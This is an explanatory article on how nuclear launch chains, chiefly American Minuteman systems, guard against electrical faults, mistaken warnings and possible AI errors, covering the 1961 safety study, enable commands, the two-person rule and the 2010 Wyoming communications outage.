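# Could an electrical fault or an AI launch nuclear missiles? Launch circuits, safeguards and human override

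## The steps between a warning and a nuclear explosion

An accidental nuclear launch is one caused by a malfunction rather than an order. People have feared such a launch since the early years of long-range missiles, because states rely on electronics that can fail to detect an attack, transmit the order to fire and ignite the rockets. A newer fear is that an artificial intelligence (AI) program could misread its data or act on a faulty signal, launching missiles before anyone can intervene. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, the United States has published by far the most about its launch systems, so most of the detail available to outsiders is American, and other countries' arrangements may differ.

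This machinery is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. It must ensure that the weapons always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and never work by accident or for anyone else. These two demands conflict. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* notes that weapons ready to fire at a moment's notice, or automatically, are also more likely to go off inadvertently.

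Eight steps lie between a warning and an explosion. Someone or something has to detect an attack, assess it, decide on a response, send the order, enable the missiles, launch them, arm the warheads and detonate them. A first strike could begin with the decision, with no warning before it.

### Detecting and assessing an attack

Infrared sensors on American satellites detect the intense heat of a large rocket's exhaust almost at once, wherever on Earth the launch takes place. Ground stations process the data and pass it to three command posts, described in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025). The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, warns of attacks on the United States and Canada. Strategic Command, in Nebraska, runs the American nuclear forces. The National Military Command Center, at the Pentagon, would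 send out any launch order. Roughly ten minutes after a launch, depending on where the missile started, one of five large ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts may also detect it in mid-flight.

Assessment means judging whether the signals show a real attack. The main technical protection is "dual phenomenology", in which the warning system compares two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Something that causes a false alarm in a heat sensor will probably not cause one in a radar at the same moment. Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then report how confident they are. Increasingly senior people join a conference call, and the president joins if the threat still looks real. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear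 planner, told Knight-Boyle that confidence can be very high but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty."

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Launch on warning means launching missiles after an attack is detected and before its warheads arrive, so every step has to fit into that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure might order a launch before the radars could confirm what the satellites detected.

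### The president's decision and the order

The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. The president can choose from a short list of prepared strike plans, ask for a new plan if there is time, or do nothing and wait for more information. A military aide accompanies the president everywhere, carrying the prepared plans in a briefcase known as the "football".

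The president carries a card, the "biscuit", which reportedly bears a random code that the National Security Agency generates each day. Reading the code proves to the officers at the command center that the caller is the president, but it does not launch any weapons. The officers then turn his order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. According to Knight-Boyle, this could take a minute. The launch crews receive the message seconds later, take a sealed card from a locked safe and compare its codes with the authentication codes in the message.

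These authentication steps verify who sent the order, but they don't test whether the warning that prompted it was true.

### Enabling, launching, arming, detonating

Two-officer crews in underground launch control centers monitor American land-based missiles and can launch them. The crew enters the plan and uses the codes in the message to unlock the missiles. A missile must receive a separate enable command before it will accept a launch command. The two officers then turn their keys together, which counts as one launch vote. Normally, a second center must also vote for the missiles to launch immediately.

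The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch sequence at a Minuteman missile site that is now a museum. Explosive gas generators would force open the 80-ton silo doors, and each missile would snap its cable to the silo as it left. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind in flight.

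A missile launch and a nuclear explosion are separate events. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2020) defines launching only as the rocket-powered flight of a nuclear-armed missile beyond the immediate area of its launch site. The warhead has its own electrical barriers, including strong links, which are switches that block arming power until they receive a signal pattern that stray electricity is very unlikely to produce. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on weapon safety, describes two strong links in each modern firing system. One responds to a pattern that a person must enter to indicate intent, and the other responds to a pattern that represents the expected flight path.

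If a fault launched a missile along its normal course, the flight itself would presumably satisfy the flight-path switch. A nuclear explosion would then depend a good deal on whether the intent signal had also reached the warhead. Even without an explosion, the launch would be very dangerous, because the satellites of the country in the missile's path would detect the same heat plume as from a real attack. Early-warning sensors cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one, or an armed warhead from a dud.

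### Accidental, unauthorized and mistaken launch

In everyday speech any launch that should not have happened is an accident. Specialists separate three cases, because different safeguards apply to each.

An accidental launch is caused by a malfunction, without anyone ordering it. An unauthorized launch is carried out by people who lack valid authority, such as a rogue crew. The obvious defense is to require codes that the crew does not hold. According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon did not finish fitting coded controls to its submarine missiles until 1997, and before then a submarine crew that had lost contact with its commanders was technically able to fire. In a mistaken launch, the proper authority gives a valid order because of false information, such as a false warning.

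A mistaken launch could happen even if all the equipment worked. In 1995 Russian radars tracked a scientific rocket from Norway, and officers mistook it for a missile from an American submarine. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, advisers had already opened President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase when the warning center worked out that the rocket posed no threat. Notice of the flight had not made it up the chain of command. If Yeltsin had ordered a strike, no code or lock would have blocked it, because the order would have been genuine.

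### What can go wrong in a circuit

A circuit carries a command either as a voltage on a wire or as a pattern of pulses. It can fail in a few ordinary ways, some much more dangerous than others.

In a short circuit, current takes an unintended path between two conductors, through worn insulation, water or a stray bit of metal. If one conductor carries power and the other leads to an igniter, the igniter gets power. An open circuit is a break in the path. This is usually the safer failure, because the command does not arrive. But a break can also block a command to stop, and it can set off a system that triggers when it loses a signal.

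Stray voltage is electrical energy that enters a circuit from outside, for example from lightning, static electricity or a surge in the power supply. Crosstalk occurs when a changing current in one wire induces a weaker current in a neighboring wire, so a legitimate pulse on one line can cause a false pulse on another.

Computers can also develop faults in their bits, the 0s and 1s in which they store all data. A bit can get stuck at one value, whatever the computer writes to it. It can also flip when it should not, perhaps because of radiation or a failing chip. If a computer stores the number of incoming missiles as an eight-bit number and the correct count is zero, a flip in the highest bit changes the count to 128.

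### Three routes from a fault to a launch

A fault could cause an accidental launch by imitating a launch command. If a steady voltage on one wire were enough to ignite a rocket motor, a single short circuit could supply it, so engineers prefer commands that are hard to produce by chance. A command of twenty pulses, each either long or short, has 2^20 possible patterns, about a million, so one random burst of noise has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of matching it. Those odds apply only to random noise. A fault further upstream could wrongly set off the device that generates the correct pattern, which would produce a perfect copy on the first attempt. Requiring several commands from separate places guards against this, provided that one fault can't trigger them all.

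A fault could also create a false warning that people believe, without touching the launch circuits. In June 1980, American warning computers indicated that 220 Soviet submarine missiles were on their way, and then 2,200. Bomber crews started their engines and missile crews opened their safes before fresh data showed no attack. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the cause was a defective computer chip that cost less than a dollar to replace. If the president had ordered a launch, it would have been a mistaken one that began with a circuit fault. Locks and authentication codes don't protect against this, because they are designed to let a genuine order through. Protection has to come before the order, from a second kind of sensor, people who question the warning, and enough time for them to do so.

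The remaining route is through an automated system that is allowed to act alone. As in the false-warning route, the error starts with a bad reading, but here the system could order a launch without anyone deciding to. That launch would also be accidental, even if every launch circuit worked as designed. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, recommends keeping an "air gap" between early-warning systems and launch commands, so that no electronic connection can carry an error from one to the other and a person has to pass on any decision to launch.

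### Automation, AI and the human in the loop

A system can launch missiles automatically without any AI. Ordinary automation follows fixed rules that an engineer wrote, such as "if two different kinds of sensor report a missile, sound the alarm". Anyone with the design can work out what such a rule will do with a given input, including a false one. With much of today's AI, developers instead give a program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit them. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can work out afterwards what it is. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software of this type for the US Space Force. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. It might well reduce them, but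 it is hard to know beforehand how such a program will treat a reading unlike anything in its examples, and a failing sensor can produce such a reading.

For either kind of machine, people's role in controlling it matters at least as much as the technology. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorizes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself but a person can stop it, which helps only if the person notices the error and has time to respond. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The American chain keeps people in the loop at both the decision and the launch.

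No government is publicly known to let an AI order a nuclear launch. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, found no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures. In February 2026 a senior defense official told reporters that a human remains in the loop on all decisions to use nuclear weapons and that the Pentagon was not considering any policy of handing the choice to AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, 2026). Secrecy limits what such evidence can prove, particularly about states that publish little.

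AI is, however, being introduced at other steps in the chain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support among AI's uses in the nuclear enterprise, all of which can affect how leaders interpret a warning. By September 2026, Shanahan was arguing in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions, more than from any direct authority over the weapons. A wrong AI assessment could then cause a false warning, as a faulty chip did in 1980.

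## The 1961 finding that an electrical fault could launch Minuteman missiles

In September 1961, about a year before the first Minuteman missiles were due to go on alert, a committee of scientists and engineers warned the US Air Force that a random electrical signal would probably launch one in about 15 hours if it reached a particular device in the missile's silo. The committee gave no figure for how likely the signal was to reach that device, but it considered the danger serious enough to recommend changing the launch system immediately. Its findings are in the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's three-volume *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), which the government has since declassified with some passages removed.

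### How the review came about

Earlier American long-range missiles used liquid fuel and needed crews nearby. Minuteman burned solid fuel, so it could wait in an unattended silo and launch within minutes. Edward Hall, the Air Force colonel behind the Minuteman concept, wanted to be able to launch a squadron of 50 missiles at a time. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation (2025), many people inside and outside the Pentagon worried about 50 missiles launching by mistake. In February 1960 President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, summarized his concerns about Minuteman's command system. That September a Pentagon weapons study found severe deficiencies in the system.

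John Rubel, a senior official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, then raised the matter with the Air Force. In November 1960 he signed a memo about Minuteman to its assistant secretary for research and development. By December General Bernard Schriever, who commanded Air Force research and development, had received the memo attached to a note headed "Minuteman Operational Characteristics of Concern to DOD".

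In June 1961 another expert committee agreed with the Pentagon study's criticisms, but the Air Force still resisted them. It replied in July with a report by two of its own Minuteman managers, and the Defense Department completely disagreed with their findings, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, asked for another review. At the end of July the secretary of the Air Force set up a committee under James Fletcher, an engineer who later ran NASA.

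Much of the resistance was about the schedule. The Air Force was developing, testing and building Minuteman at the same time, and it had promised the first missile to Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers and missiles, by July 1962. A major change could take two years to get through testing. Fletcher's committee found the Ballistic Systems Division, which managed the program, cooperative in most respects but reluctant to recommend changes that would threaten its schedule. The division was also wary of "quick and dirty" changes that might make the system less reliable, and the committee thought this caution was justified.

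The committee also believed that the Air Force could have made all the safety changes two or three years earlier, when it was reviewing the original design. Strategic Air Command had contributed to those reviews, but its priorities differed from those of the Pentagon and the president's science advisers.

### From the control center to the rocket motor

A Minuteman squadron had 50 silos and five launch control centers, each responsible for ten missiles. About 1,000 wires ran from each center into a buried network connecting the whole squadron. They carried launch commands, inhibit commands (which suspend a launch command already sent), test commands, maintenance signals and status reports. The committee compared the squadron to one big digital computer. Because so many functions shared the same cables, the committee thought it was almost impossible to analyze every way the network could fail.

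The designers wanted the network to work even after a nuclear attack, so each silo relayed any valid launch or inhibit command to its neighbors. A command entering the network at any point could then reach all 50 missiles through whatever cables survived. But a false command could spread the same way if it got past the devices meant to block it.

Normally two centers had to send launch commands. A single command would take effect only after a six-hour delay. Each launch message was 56 bits long. When one arrived, electronics in the silo identified the center that had sent it and blocked further launch messages from that center, so one center could not supply both commands. The electronics also read the war plan, which determined whether the missile would launch at once or after a preset delay of up to half an hour, and stored an 18-bit section of the message called the fire code.

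The last check was an electromechanical decoder, a small rotor. The electronics sent it the fire code one bit at a time. Each correct bit moved the rotor forward one step, and any wrong bit sent it back to the start. After 18 correct steps in a row, the launch command went out on five wires and started a countdown of less than a minute.

A moving part made sense because the earlier checks relied on electronic logic, and a mechanical device was unlikely to fail in the same way. But the decoder came after those checks, so stray current that reached its input directly would bypass them. It would presumably also bypass the two-vote requirement, because the electronics upstream counted the votes.

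### How long noise would take to find the code

The committee's engineers were worried about how quickly the decoder could try again after a wrong bit, not about the length of the code. They estimated that each test would take around a tenth of a second with random pulses coming in. Since 18 bits can form 2^18, or 262,144, patterns, they concluded that in about 15 hours a "random electrical signal would probably trigger a launch".

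They did not show their calculation, and "per test" can mean two things. If it means one attempt at the whole code, the average wait is 262,144 × 0.1 seconds, or 7.3 hours. If it means one bit, the average wait is 14.6 hours, which is very close to their figure.

The second number comes from asking how many random bits it takes, on average, to get 18 correct ones in a row. Call the average for a run of k correct bits E(k). To complete a run of k, the decoder must first get k − 1 in a row and then take one more bit. Half the time that bit is correct and the run is complete. The other half of the time the rotor returns to the start and needs another E(k) bits. So:

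E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + ½E(k), which simplifies to E(k) = 2E(k − 1) + 2.

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14 and so on, or 2^(k+1) − 2 in general. For 18 bits, the expected number is 2^19 − 2, or 524,286, which would take 14.6 hours on average at ten bits a second. The chance of a launch would be even within about ten hours and roughly 81% within a day.

The quick reset made the decoder much easier to trigger by chance. Half of random attempts fail on the first bit and another quarter on the second, so the average attempt uses about two bits before the rotor starts again. If the decoder had read all 18 bits before rejecting a wrong code, the average wait at the same speed would have been about five and a half days.

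As a simple improvement, the committee proposed that the decoder be unable to try again for at least a minute after a wrong code. If that delay followed every failed attempt, the average wait would rise to 262,144 minutes, or about 182 days. If it began only after the rotor had taken at least one correct step, half of the attempts would not trigger the delay, and the average wait would be about 91 days.

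How much this helps depends on how long a fault could last. The engineers assumed one month in their own estimates of random input, because a hardware failure could go undetected for that long.

| Assumption about the decoder | Average wait for a match | Chance of a match within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 second per attempt | 7.3 hours | Practically certain |
| 0.1 second per bit | 14.6 hours | Practically certain |
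| One-minute delay after an attempt with at least one correct bit | 91 days | About 28% |
| One-minute delay after every failed attempt | 182 days | About 15% |

The delay is a huge improvement, but it would still leave a substantial chance of a launch if random pulses continued for a month.

### What the calculation assumes

All of these figures assume that random pulses have bypassed the earlier checks and are reaching the decoder, and that each bit is equally likely to be right or wrong whatever came before it. They also assume that nobody notices and that nothing else in the launch sequence stops the missile. A real fault might behave differently, because a failing component often produces a regular pattern, which could repeat forever without matching the code or happen to match it quickly.

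The pulses would also need to be strong, because the decoder's relays took a large current to move. This rules out most faint electrical noise. But the engineers thought that, given the ways power supplies can fail, such a current "may not be particularly unlikely". A power supply converts incoming electricity into the steady voltages that equipment needs, and a failing one can instead deliver surges or an intermittent current.

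They also pointed out that a fault in the electronics just ahead of the decoder might generate the fire code itself. This would need only weak signals, not a large current, and the circuit already contained clock pulses with the right timing.

During tests, all the vital parts of the launch system were electrically active, and the test procedure itself bypassed some of the decoder's protection. The engineers noted that major accidents had most often happened during tests and exercises, when people had removed one or more safeguards. The committee was particularly worried about the months between the activation of the first missile and the completion of the first 50. It called this period "extremely dangerous", because several of the squadron's safety rules would not yet be in effect.

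So the 15-hour figure shows that the decoder, the last check before ignition, would have offered little protection against a persistent random signal. It does not give the odds of an accidental Minuteman launch, which would also depend on how often such a signal occurred and reached the decoder.

### Why the committee distrusted tiny probabilities

The engineers compared the existing design with four proposed alternatives, grading each as satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. They rated the existing design unsatisfactory on the risk of accidentally launching a single missile. They rated it marginal on the risk of accidentally launching a whole squadron, which they thought was lower but still uncomfortably high. The circuit layout helps explain the difference. Each silo had its own decoder, so a fault in one would launch one missile, whereas a squadron launch would probably require a false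 command that the network accepted and passed on.

These grades conflicted with the Air Force's requirements, which specified an extremely small probability that the equipment would cause a launch over ten years, and an even smaller one for a particular component. The committee argued that "probabilities that small have very little meaning", because the chance of having overlooked the worst kind of failure was probably much higher than the calculated chance of a launch. It did not say that the arithmetic was wrong.

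Suppose, for example, that there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysts have missed a serious failure mode, and that such a failure would have one chance in 100 of launching a missile over the ten years. That possibility alone adds a launch risk of one in 100,000. If the calculated risk from all the known failures is far below that, reducing it further hardly changes the total.

The committee had reasons to think something might be missing. Nobody had run a weapon system this automated. Telephone engineers knew a lot about the reliability of buried cables, but nobody had relied on cables to carry so many different coded signals over such distances and in such varied conditions. Analysts had not been able to work out what corrosion or short circuits might do. One contractor thought the separation between the command cables and some neighboring communication lines might be only 10 decibels,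 which would let a tenth of a signal's power leak across as crosstalk.

The engineers wrote that the only really effective test of whether missiles would launch by accident would be the planned deployment itself, with 600 missiles standing ready across the north-central United States. They thought simulations and laboratory tests could still check some of the assumptions, such as how the decoder behaved when it received random signals. They also suggested that Western Electric, which was already studying possible failures, test the 15-hour estimate.

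The committee could point to actual weaknesses, some of which the Ballistic Systems Division had already found. These were a good reason to doubt the very small probabilities and add another barrier to the circuit, even without an agreed figure for the risk. The mere possibility of an unknown failure, which an analyst can always raise, would not have shown that the danger was large.

### A second command

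The committee's main recommendation was a separate enable command, which led to the one that Minuteman crews still use. The engineers graded five designs, and only the two with an enable command earned "satisfactory" for preventing accidental launches of both a single missile and a squadron.

The committee first imagined stationing one or more officers at every silo, in a hardened room beside the missile. They would control a switch that, when open, cut the power to the igniter and to the motor that opened the silo door. On receiving the right order, they would close the switch. No electronic fault could launch the missile while the switch was open.

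The Ballistic Systems Division objected that staffing 600 silos around the clock would double the missile's operating costs over five years, and that the officers would be hard to protect from a nuclear blast. It also feared that engineers would become less careful about the rest of the system if they knew a person was guarding the switch. The committee was unimpressed by this last objection, which it considered a matter of training and procedure.

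They compromised by moving the officer's controls to the launch control center, with one enable switch for each of its ten missiles. Each enable switch would operate a motor-driven switch in the silo, adapted from a safety device that maintenance crews already used. In its safe position, the motor-driven switch would break the circuits for igniting the first stage, removing the silo door and arming some of the missile's explosive devices. A related switch would keep launch commands from registering as votes in the silo's electronics.

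The new switch dealt with the decoder problem in a way that a longer code could not. It was in series with the igniter, so current had to pass through it to start the motor. If noise drove the decoder through all 18 steps, the launch command would go out on its five wires, but the igniter would still have no power.

The committee admitted that this was weaker than having someone at the silo. The officer would be at the far end of a long cable, relying on a motor to move the real switch, and the enable controls would be in the same room as the launch controls. But the Air Force could install the system in time for the first missiles, and the committee considered the improvement in safety well worth the compromise.

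### Watching the decoder and resetting the missiles

The committee also wanted someone to keep track of the decoder's wheel at all times. The wheel protects the missile best at the start, when it still needs 18 correct bits. If a worn part made it fall back only to step 12 after each wrong bit, it would need just six correct bits in a row, which random pulses at ten a second would supply in about 13 seconds on average.

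A remote monitor would show the wheel's position at the control center, and people would also inspect the mechanism on periodic visits. The committee said no missile should go on alert without some form of monitoring. The Ballistic Systems Division agreed to provide the monitor from the second wing onward (a wing had 150 missiles) and to add it to the first wing later. Until then, the first wing would meet the committee's condition only if the visits counted as monitoring.

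The inhibit command created another problem. If one center sent a launch command and another suspended it, the missiles stayed in a "cocked" condition, in which a single launch command from a different center would start the countdown. Some of the centers might not know the missiles were in this condition, and returning them to normal required action at each silo. Even if the crews had suspended a false launch command in time, up to 50 missiles could have remained one command away from launching. The committee expected the launch officers to be "quite trigger happy" after such a scare.

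It recommended that the missiles reset automatically after a short delay, and that every control center have an indicator showing when the missiles were cocked. The logic would have to prevent any single officer from blocking a valid launch forever by repeating the inhibit command.

### Why a cut cable would arm the missile

With the enable system, engineers had to decide what should happen if its cable broke. They chose to have the missile arm itself.

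While a missile's enable switch at the control center was set to "safe", the equipment would send a steady tone along the cable to the missile's silo. Turning the switch to "arm" would stop the tone, which would cause the silo to close the igniter circuit. But a broken cable, a failed tone generator or a loss of power at the control center would also keep the tone from reaching the silo, and so would arm the missile.

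The reason was fear of a Soviet attack. If the missiles needed a signal to become armed, a single explosion that cut the cables around one control center would disable ten of them, even if their silos survived, giving an enemy an easy way to prevent retaliation. With the tone arrangement, the missiles would still be able to launch after such an explosion and could receive launch commands through other cables.

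An armed missile would still need a launch command. But a simple break in a circuit, usually one of the safer faults, would also remove the new barrier in peacetime. A lightning strike, for example, might break the enable cable and send a surge into the silo's electronics. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that people had assumed were independent. The decoder would again be the last safeguard between the surge and the igniter.

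The crew might not realize what had happened. Normally the control center would receive a signal when the switch in the silo moved to "arm", but it received the same signal when someone took the silo's telephone off the hook. If the direct line to the silo was down, the missile would arm without any clear indication at the center. Restoring the tone would make the missile safe again after a delay. The engineers included the delay so that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would not make the switch flutter.

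The enable system therefore protected well against a fault confined to the launch circuit, but much less well against damage that also affected its own cable. The committee's engineers did not consider it a permanent solution and recommended a completely new command system by the fifth wing.

### What the Air Force installed

On October 24, 1961, less than a month after the report's date, Boeing issued a contract change to make the command-and-control changes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, the work substantially modified most of the existing command equipment, and Boeing had to complete it without delaying the first wing's deployment in October 1962.

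The enable command became a permanent part of Minuteman, and the Air Force later added a code lock to it. The foundation's history does not list the new parts individually, so it does not establish whether the first missiles on alert had the one-minute delay, or an enable switch that armed the missile when its cable broke.

The changes did not remove the timer that lets a single launch vote take effect after a delay. Eric Schlosser wrote in *Command and Control*, a 2013 book about nuclear weapons accidents, that the new system had eliminated it. Blair (2014) corrected this in *MAD Fiction*, an otherwise admiring review of the book. Crews could no longer set the timer themselves, but one center's vote could still launch all 50 missiles after at least 30 minutes, unless another crew in the squadron canceled it.

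## The two-person rule, launch votes and the power to cancel a launch

The enable command protects mainly against faults in the launch circuit. To guard against rogue or mistaken officers, the US military uses the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to act together in any critical step. Minuteman crews follow a version of this rule at two levels. Each launch vote requires two officers, and an immediate launch normally requires votes from two control centers. Other crews in the squadron can cancel a launch that only one center has voted for, although a breakdown in Wyoming in 2010 raised doubts about whether they always could.

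### From the message to the key turn

*In Nuclear Silos, Death Wears a Snuggie* describes a practice launch from Noonan's time as a launch officer in Wyoming. Three letters blinked on the console to show that an order was coming in, and both officers took down binders of codes. Noonan read the message's six characters aloud, and his deputy agreed and wrote them down. The characters meant that the crew should immediately launch all ten of its missiles.

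The crew then checks the message against the sealed codes in its safe, which also holds the launch keys. If the codes match, the crew sets the missiles to the chosen war plan and enters the enable code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a nuclear policy researcher, warned in *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) that one wrong digit could switch war plans, making the difference between hitting remote missiles in Siberia and destroying Moscow.

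Crews have received the enable code with the launch order only since 1977. Before then, the control center held everything a crew needed to enable its missiles. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by having fewer crews, each on duty more often, and to let one officer sleep during a shift. It removed the code from the control centers so that the officer who stayed awake could not enable the missiles alone. According to Blair (2015), crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule.

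Finally, the officers turn their keys. The National Park Service explains that the two launch switches at an older control center, now a museum, are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both at once. In the mid-1990s the Air Force moved both officers to a single console, which Adkins describes in *ICBM Command and Control*. The crew now has to turn four switches together, which takes four hands. Noonan's crew finished its preparations in less than a minute, with 30 seconds left before the launch time. Both officers watched for a message canceling the order, and when none came, they counted down and turned the switches.

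### How the votes combine

The second launch vote can come from another control center or from an airborne command post. In Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, an officer in charge of launch codes says, "One crew can't launch by themselves." This is true of an immediate launch, but a single vote still starts the timer that Blair described in his review of Schlosser's book.

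For missiles that have already received a valid enable code, the public accounts suggest these outcomes:

| Commands from the control centers | Result |
|---|---|
| Two launch votes | Launch at once, or at the time set by the war plan |
| One launch vote and no inhibit command | Launch after a delay of about 30 minutes |
| One launch vote and an inhibit command from another center | Launch suspended |
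| Launch votes from several centers and an inhibit command from one | Launch goes ahead |

The last rule prevents a single crew from blocking a valid order. The timer presumably exists so that a squadron could still retaliate if an attack left only one of its control centers working. But it also means the missiles will launch if the other four crews do nothing. To stop an unauthorized launch, those crews have to notice the vote, realize no valid order is behind it and send an inhibit command within about half an hour.

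They also need a working network that lets any of the five centers monitor and command all 50 missiles. The original system had no encryption. It relied on strong cable casings filled with pressurized air, so a cut would lower the pressure and set off an alarm. In the 1970s the Air Force added encryption and had a second center check changes to a missile's stored data, including its targets. While one center sends the new data, another compares it with what it should be, and any mismatch aborts the change.

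If every crew in a squadron were dead, people aboard an aircraft could still launch the missiles. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that crews must answer a prompt from the system every six hours. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the missiles become ready to accept a launch command from an airborne command post. They launch only if someone sends a valid command.

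A submarine has no neighboring control center that could add a vote or cancel one. Its crew checks the order against authentication codes on board, then brings the submarine up to a depth of about 150 feet and starts the missiles' guidance gyroscopes. It can then fire one missile every 15 seconds. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon discovered that hackers might have been able to take control of a radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy responded by requiring crews to confirm any unexpected launch order through a second source, according to Blair's *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat, 2017).

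### What two people cannot check

These rules are a strong defense against one person acting alone. An officer who wanted to start a war would have to persuade or overpower a colleague, obtain an enable code that is not in the control center, and then either get a second crew to vote for launch or hope four crews failed to respond for half an hour.

These safeguards do much less to prevent a mistaken launch, because the crew can check an order's codes but not the reason for it. One night in 1973, Blair and his crewmate in Montana received a message telling them to prepare to fire. They took out their keys and codes, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited. They did not know that Nixon was asleep and that a group of his officials had ordered a worldwide alert without him because they feared the Soviet Union would send troops to the Middle East. Blair also knew of an exercise in which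 Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. If an order had valid codes but resulted from a false warning, a second control center would not help, because it would be checking the same order.

The two-person rule does not bind the president, who can give the order alone, and it cannot stop a fault between the crew and the rocket motor. Blair (2015) quotes a 1962 crew manual on what to do if a missile's equipment sent a "programmer launch acceptance alarm". This alarm meant that about half of the conditions for launch had been met and that one more error or malfunction could start the countdown. The crew was supposed to calibrate the missile, which would prevent a launch for about two hours and 40 minutes. After that, according to Blair, Strategic Air Command's only remaining plan was to park a truck in neutral on the silo lid, in the hope that it would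 fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. He says security teams parked trucks on silos several times during the Cold War, sometimes because of false signs that a launch was in progress.

### How independent are two people?

If each officer fails at a check once in every 1,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in every million attempts, since 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

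Now suppose that 5% of each person's failures have a cause that affects both of them. If p is one person's failure rate and β is the proportion of failures with a shared cause, the rate at which both fail is roughly:

βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000.

This rate is about 50 times what it would be if the people acted independently, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third person affected by the same causes would lower the rate by less than 2%. Halving the shared causes would cut it almost in half.

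The numbers are only illustrative, but errors can easily have shared causes. Two officers on a crew have the same training, follow the same checklist and may be equally tired. Reading a message aloud is a good way to catch slips, but it also lets the deputy hear the commander's answer before giving one. For a valid order based on a false warning, β is close to 100%, because every crew receives the same order and the codes match for all of them.

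People can also break the rules together. In 2013 the Air Force punished two crews, one in North Dakota and one in Montana, for leaving the control center's blast door open while one officer slept. Both officers must be awake when the door is open, to keep intruders out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that the Air Force punished both the commander and the deputy in each case. The general in charge blamed a lack of discipline, not poor training.

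A crisis can put a whole base under pressure at once. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the head of Strategic Air Command ordered the commander at Malmstrom, in Montana, to find a way to launch the first Minuteman missiles, although Boeing had not finished testing them. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *Missile crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* says the airmen had to "kluge the system". According to Connor, in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, the political scientist Scott Sagan found evidence that officers had rigged the missiles so they could launch them immediately on their own. Only the first group of ten missiles was ready, so there was presumably no second control center to vote on a launch.

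### The night 50 missiles went silent

Shortly before 2 a.m. on October 23, 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. A lieutenant who called for support said they had "no idea what's happening right now", according to transcripts quoted in VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*. At 3:17 a.m. an officer woke a colonel and began the briefing by saying that nothing had launched and nobody was dead.

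The control centers normally take turns checking the missiles' condition. That night one center transmitted in the wrong time slot. It "didn't wait to take its turn", an Air Force spokesman told Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The network's design may have made the problem worse, because sites that relay every command to their neighbors would also relay badly timed ones.

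Isolating the problem took about 45 minutes. The crews switched control of all 50 missiles to one center, and normal monitoring returned after they shut down the faulty center. Security teams with cameras spent several hours checking every silo. The alarms for silo intrusion and warhead removal were reportedly offline during the failure, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010).

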